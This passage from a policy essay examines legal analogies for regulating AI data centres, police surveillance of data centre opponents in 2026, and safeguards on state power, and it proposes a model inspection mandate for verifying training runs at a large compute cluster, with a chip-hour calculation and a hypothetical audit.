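Lawyers argued about a similar analogy when the internet was new. Some early writers described cyberspace as a separate place and concluded that territorial governments should not regulate it. Hunter (2003), in *Cyberspace as Place, and the Tragedy of the Digital Anticommons*, recalled that people had compared it to the American West, with free land and communities that made their own rules. He argued that thinking of cyberspace as a place was by then helping private owners to enclose it.

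Hunter feared an anticommons, a situation in which so many people can forbid the use of something that nobody can use it effectively. He was writing about private property, but governments could create a similar problem at a data centre. In the Kenyan example, any of three governments could obstruct a proper check, and none could complete one alone.

Lemley (2003) noted in *Place and Cyberspace* the irony that people had called cyberspace a place to keep the law out, and courts were now using the same metaphor to apply the law of land. In 2000, for example, a federal judge stopped a company from using software to collect auction listings from eBay's public website, partly by comparing its visits to trespass. Three years later, the California Supreme Court took a narrower view, holding that a former Intel employee had not trespassed on the company's computers by emailing its staff, because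 the emails had not damaged the computers or stopped them from working properly.

In the Intel ruling, the court found a good way to test an analogy by asking whether the harm that justified the old rule was present in the new case. A lawmaker could ask the same about a data centre. Keeping visitors out can protect a park's wildlife from trampling, but it does not stop a hacker in another country from attacking a server hall.

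The analogy lawmakers use can also influence which agency they choose. The armed forces seem like natural guardians to lawmakers who think of compute as territory, while those who think of it as something more like banking will probably look for auditors. Neither comparison settles which agency should do the monitoring, but the banking one is closer to most of the work.

A later dispute was about data. In *The Un-Territoriality of Data* (2015), the law professor Jennifer Daskal argued that territory is a poor guide to which government should have access to data. Data can cross borders in an instant, a company can split one file between countries, and users often don't know where their files are. Andrew Keane Woods replied in *Against Data Exceptionalism* (2016) that data is less unusual than Daskal's argument suggests. It is stored on physical machines, and courts have long dealt with other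 assets that are hard to locate, such as debts.

The best-known case began in 2013, when American investigators wanted emails that Microsoft kept in Ireland. A federal appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016 because the warrant law did not cover data stored abroad. Congress then passed the CLOUD Act, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding it.

Daskal's argument fits model weights and usage logs well, because a company can move or copy them quickly, but it fits the machines much less well. A large training site needs land, power and cooling, and its owner cannot move all of these quickly. The American government already defines such sites partly by their electricity use. A July 2025 order applies to data centre projects that add more than 100 megawatts of demand for AI work (Federal Register, 2025). A host government can find, tax and disconnect a site of that size, but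 it cannot do all of this to software.

The same order encourages the use of federal land for data centres and describes that land's purpose as serving "the prosperity and security of the American people". A purpose this broad could justify almost any use, so it helps little in deciding who should control what happens on the land, which would have to be set out separately in a lease or statute.

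## Limiting the mandate and judging how it is used

If a mandate's purpose is as broad as "prosperity and security", a reviewer cannot tell when officials have gone beyond it. This is already a problem in the United States, where police have a duty to protect data centres and have started watching people who lawfully oppose the centres.

### The monitoring of data centre opponents

Fusion centres are offices where federal, state and local police share intelligence. Several were tracking town halls and budget meetings where residents complained about data centres, according to Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried AI Backlash Could Turn Into*. A centre in northern Virginia listed "observation" and "photography" of AI data centres as suspicious activities, according to Android Authority's *Anti-AI activism might land you on a law enforcement watchlist* (2026). Daniel Boguslaw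 first reported this story in WIRED on 26 May 2026, using more than 1,000 pages of unpublished documents from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centres.

A few days later Sledge and Biddle (2026), in *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI*, published a bulletin from a fusion centre inside the Philadelphia Police Department. The bulletin described "disruptive First Amendment activity", meaning protest and speech that the Constitution protects, as an indicator of risk from violent extremists. Its evidence included people talking online about burning down data centres, but also a Facebook meme and references to an anti-robot movement in the novel *Dune*. The analysts had "medium confidence" that data centres in the region could face attack, but admitted they knew of no specific plans.

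The police say they are not treating opposition as a crime. Sergeant Eric Gripp, a spokesman, would not discuss the bulletin or say whether the monitoring continued. He said such reports were meant to alert other agencies to possible threats, and that the centre respected the right to protest peacefully, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media suggest data centers could* (2026). The newspaper could not independently verify the bulletin. The FBI told Gizmodo that it investigates people who commit or intend to commit violence or federal crimes. Homeland Security did not immediately reply.

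There has been serious violence since the December 2025 bulletin. In April 2026 someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who supported a local data centre, and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS", according to CBS News' *Indianapolis city councilor says his home was shot at 13 times*. The same month, prosecutors allege, a 20-year-old man travelled from Texas to San Francisco to kill Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and threw a petrol bomb at his gate (FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home*). The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, reported a rise in direct threats online, most often to sabotage data centres.

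But watching public meetings is a poor way to find the few people who are dangerous. Days before the shooting, Gibson spoke at a meeting where most of the crowd stood to show they opposed the project. An officer who treated opposition as a warning sign would have had to suspect most of the room. After the shooting, one of the neighbourhood groups against the project condemned the attack and denied any involvement. GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) cites a study that found a "robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence. That is a reason to study the problem, but it is of little use for judging any individual, since about seven in ten Americans oppose having an AI data centre near their homes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of ‘anti-tech extremists’*.

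The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* recommends that analysts look for a specific target, reconnaissance, capability and movement towards action, rather than opposition to AI alone. If the allegations are true, the man accused of attacking Altman's home would have met this test, because he had a named victim and fuel, and had travelled well over a thousand miles. Most of the Philadelphia posts would not have met it. Photography can be reconnaissance, but journalists and neighbours also take photographs, so police should require at least one of the other signs before opening a file.

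The dispute now extends to whether AI should count as critical infrastructure. Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, cites unnamed sources who say this status would serve largely to increase surveillance of AI's critics. Readers cannot check those sources, and supporters instead justify the status by saying that so many other essential services now depend on AI. Congress could address both concerns by granting the status but forbidding agencies to use it to share information about lawful protest.

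### Eight safeguards and how well they have worked

If a statute states what a power is for, officials cannot decide that for themselves. Courts can enforce such a limit. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down Indianapolis police roadblocks set up to find drugs, because their main purpose was ordinary crime control and not road safety. The city had admitted this, so the case is less useful against officials who hide their purpose. A narrow purpose also delays the response to a new danger, because the agency has to go back to Congress.

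Guarding should be separate from policing, so that a force permanently stationed at the gate does not gradually start investigating the company, its staff or the protesters outside. Britain does this at civil nuclear sites, where an armed constabulary protects the site and a separate regulator inspects it. The arrangement has lasted two decades, although nobody has compared it with a combined force. Its main drawback is that each body may assume the other has dealt with a warning.

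Expiry dates work best when renewal requires a vote. The law behind the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records expired in June 2015, which forced Congress to decide what to do. The next day it passed a law that ended the collection after a transition of about six months. Under the National Emergencies Act, by contrast, a president can renew an emergency by signing a notice, and presidents have renewed the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 for more than four decades. The drawback of requiring a vote is that a useful power can lapse because of an unrelated dispute, as Section 702 did in June.

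Requiring approval before entry is meant to prevent speculative searches, but the evidence that it works is mixed. Between 1979 and 2012 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court refused only about a dozen of more than 33,000 applications. Officials may have prepared their applications carefully, or the judges may have been too trusting. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in applications the court had approved to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign. A judge who hears only one side depends on that side's honesty, so the operator of a data centre should normally have a chance to reply. This would take little time compared with a training run.

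Limits on sharing information address cases where one agency collects records for a good reason and another then uses them for something else. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), for example, denies keeping a database of protesters, but NPR's *ICE denies having a protester database* (2026) reported on a letter in which ICE's departing chief said that the agency keeps records on people it never arrested. He gave "facility security" as one reason for collecting information at protests, and anyone guarding a data centre could give the same reason.

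Even strict limits can fail in an emergency. American census records were confidential until Congress suspended the rule in 1942, and researchers later found that the Census Bureau had given the Secret Service the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington area. An agency that never collects names cannot pass them on. Limits on the information it does need slow warnings, but an emergency exception can reduce the delay.

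A right to contest findings catches mistakes the agency has missed, and it can work even when some of the evidence is secret. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell its wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. Two years later a federal appeals court held that the company should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to answer it. The court required a fair procedure but did not overrule the president's judgement about security. But appeals take time, and even a summary of the evidence may reveal something about how the government got it.

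Someone with security clearance also has to review what the agency keeps secret. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board studied the phone records programme and found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. That finding helped Congress end it. But in January 2025 President Trump removed three of the board's members, leaving it without a quorum. Legislators cannot easily do this job by writing letters. When Senator Ed Markey asked ICE about a protester database, the agency answered about a terrorist watchlist, which he had not asked about and ICE does not run, according to Mother Jones' *ICE finds a new way to dodge Congress* (2026). A reviewer needs the right to search the files, although giving more people access to secrets somewhat increases the risk of a leak.

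Delayed publication lets outsiders judge an agency without helping attackers in the meantime. The court ruling that a data centre company did not have to assist with surveillance came out in redacted form in 2023, early enough for lawyers to scrutinise Congress's changes to the law the following year. The statute has to require publication, because the White House reportedly told the government's civilian AI testing centre to stop publishing its findings. The delay should also end before Congress votes on renewal.

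### A model mandate for one cluster

This mandate is for checking training runs at the 140-megawatt cluster in the earlier example, which has 100,000 H100-class chips and is in the United States. The time limits are suggestions.

1. Purpose. A civilian agency may use these powers only to check that the operator has declared every training run above 10²⁶ operations.
2. Coverage. The powers cover the cluster's chips, any chips that replace them, and any other machines in the country that work on the same training run.
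3. Guarding. The operator and the police guard the site, and the armed forces may defend it against a military attack. Guards may not read training records, and inspectors may not search or detain people.
4. Records. The operator reports the chip-hours that each job used every quarter, and keeps its logs for two years. If it cannot account for 10 million chip-hours in a quarter, the agency may demand detailed records of the jobs on those chips.
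5. Entry. Inspectors may enter up to once a week, on random dates that a judge has approved in advance, or with a warrant based on a particular suspicion. If someone is in immediate danger or evidence is about to disappear, they may enter at once, but must justify this to a judge within 48 hours.
6. Secrets. Inspectors may not copy model weights or customers' data unless a warrant specifically allows it.
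7. Passing information on. A judge must approve each transfer beforehand and limit what the recipient may do with the information. In an emergency, the agency may ask for approval up to 48 hours afterwards. It may not collect or pass on information about lawful protest.
8. Contesting findings. The operator, and any customer whose work would have to stop, has 14 days to answer a draft finding and may then appeal to a court. A lawyer with security clearance may see secret evidence on their behalf.
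9. Review. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, examines the records of every entry and transfer each year.
10. Publication. The agency publishes its yearly totals within 90 days and its reasons for each entry within two years, unless a judge extends the delay.
11. Expiry. The powers end after three years unless Congress votes to renew them. The agency then deletes whatever it does not need for an open case.

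The limit in clause 4 comes from a short calculation. If each chip achieves 40% of its maximum speed, or 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) = about 69 million chip-hours.

The whole cluster supplies about 218 million chip-hours in a quarter, so an operator could hide three such runs in one quarter if nobody checked the logs. If the operator always kept its missing hours just below the limit of 10 million, hiding one run would take about seven quarters. If it installed faster B200-class chips, the limit would have to fall to about 4.4 million. The logs may be false, so inspectors also need to compare samples of them with the machines.

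A mandate to prevent the theft of model weights could keep the same structure, but several clauses would change.

| Clause | Checking training runs | Preventing theft of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Chips that work on the same run | Every place that holds a copy of the weights, including backups |
| Records | Chip-hours for each job | Who can reach the weights, and what data leaves the network |
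| Entry | Frequent visits to check chips and logs | Fewer visits, plus attempted break-ins by hired testers |
| Passing information on | Approval first, except in an emergency | An immediate warning to the FBI if a theft seems to be under way, with approval afterwards |
| Contesting findings | The operator and its customers | Also employees who lose their access after vetting |
| Publication | Reasons within two years | No details of a weakness until the operator has fixed it |

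The comparison also helps apply the earlier test of whether powers fit their stated purpose. An agency charged with preventing theft has little need to know how many chip-hours each customer's job uses, and an agency charged with monitoring training runs has little need for employees' vetting files. If a bill grants access to both kinds of record, its sponsors should say that it has two purposes and defend each.

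### Auditing a year of entries

Suppose the reviewer receives the following totals, invented for this example, after the first year. Inspectors entered the site 50 times, 12 of them outside the stated purpose. The agency confirmed four findings, each from a different entry. It passed information to other bodies nine times and had prior approval for two of those transfers.

| Measure | Calculation | Rate |
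|---|---|---|
| Entries outside the stated purpose | 12 ÷ 50 | 24% |
| Entries that led to a confirmed finding | 4 ÷ 50 | 8% |
| Transfers with approval beforehand | 2 ÷ 9 | 22% |
| Transfers without it | 7 ÷ 9 | 78% |

The 24% could have several causes. Inspectors may have started using their weekly visits to look into other matters, which would be mission creep. They may instead have responded to one emergency that needed a dozen visits. The agency may also have recorded the purposes of visits carelessly, in which case the true figure could be higher or lower.

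An 8% finding rate means little unless we know how the agency chose its visits. If most were random, we would expect few findings at an honest site, and the visits may still have deterred violations. If inspectors had claimed a strong suspicion each time, finding nothing in 46 of 50 visits would suggest that their suspicions were poorly founded or that the judge was approving weak applications.

The transfers are the most worrying figure, although there were only nine, so one more prior approval would have raised the rate from 22% to 33%. The seven transfers without prior approval were not necessarily unlawful, because clause 7 allows approval afterwards in an emergency. There were also more transfers than findings, so unless the agency sent the same finding to several bodies, at least five transfers were about something it had not confirmed.

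The same totals could describe two very different years, and the reviewer would need the underlying records to tell which one had happened.

| Further record | Would suggest mission creep | Would suggest a justified response |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of the 12 entries | One or two a month, becoming more frequent | All within a week of one incident |
| Written reasons | Vague, or added after the visit | Specific, and written at the time |
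| Findings from the 12 entries | None | Two or three of the four |
| Recipients of the seven transfers | Police units that follow protest groups | The FBI and companies under attack |
| Approval afterwards | Nobody asked for it | A judge approved all seven within 48 hours |
| What happened next | The visits became routine | The visits stopped, or the agency asked Congress for a wider purpose |

The reviewer should also read the internal messages sent before the 12 entries. If managers planned from the start to use the weekly visits for other work, the stated purpose may have been a pretext, and the problem would have begun before any mission creep.

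An entry can be unlawful even if the agency had a good reason for it. If the 12 visits stopped a real attack but nobody went to the judge within 48 hours, the agency still broke clause 5, and Congress might respond by making the emergency procedure easier to use. The reviewer should count any entry with missing records as a breach, because otherwise inspectors could improve the agency's results by keeping poorer records.
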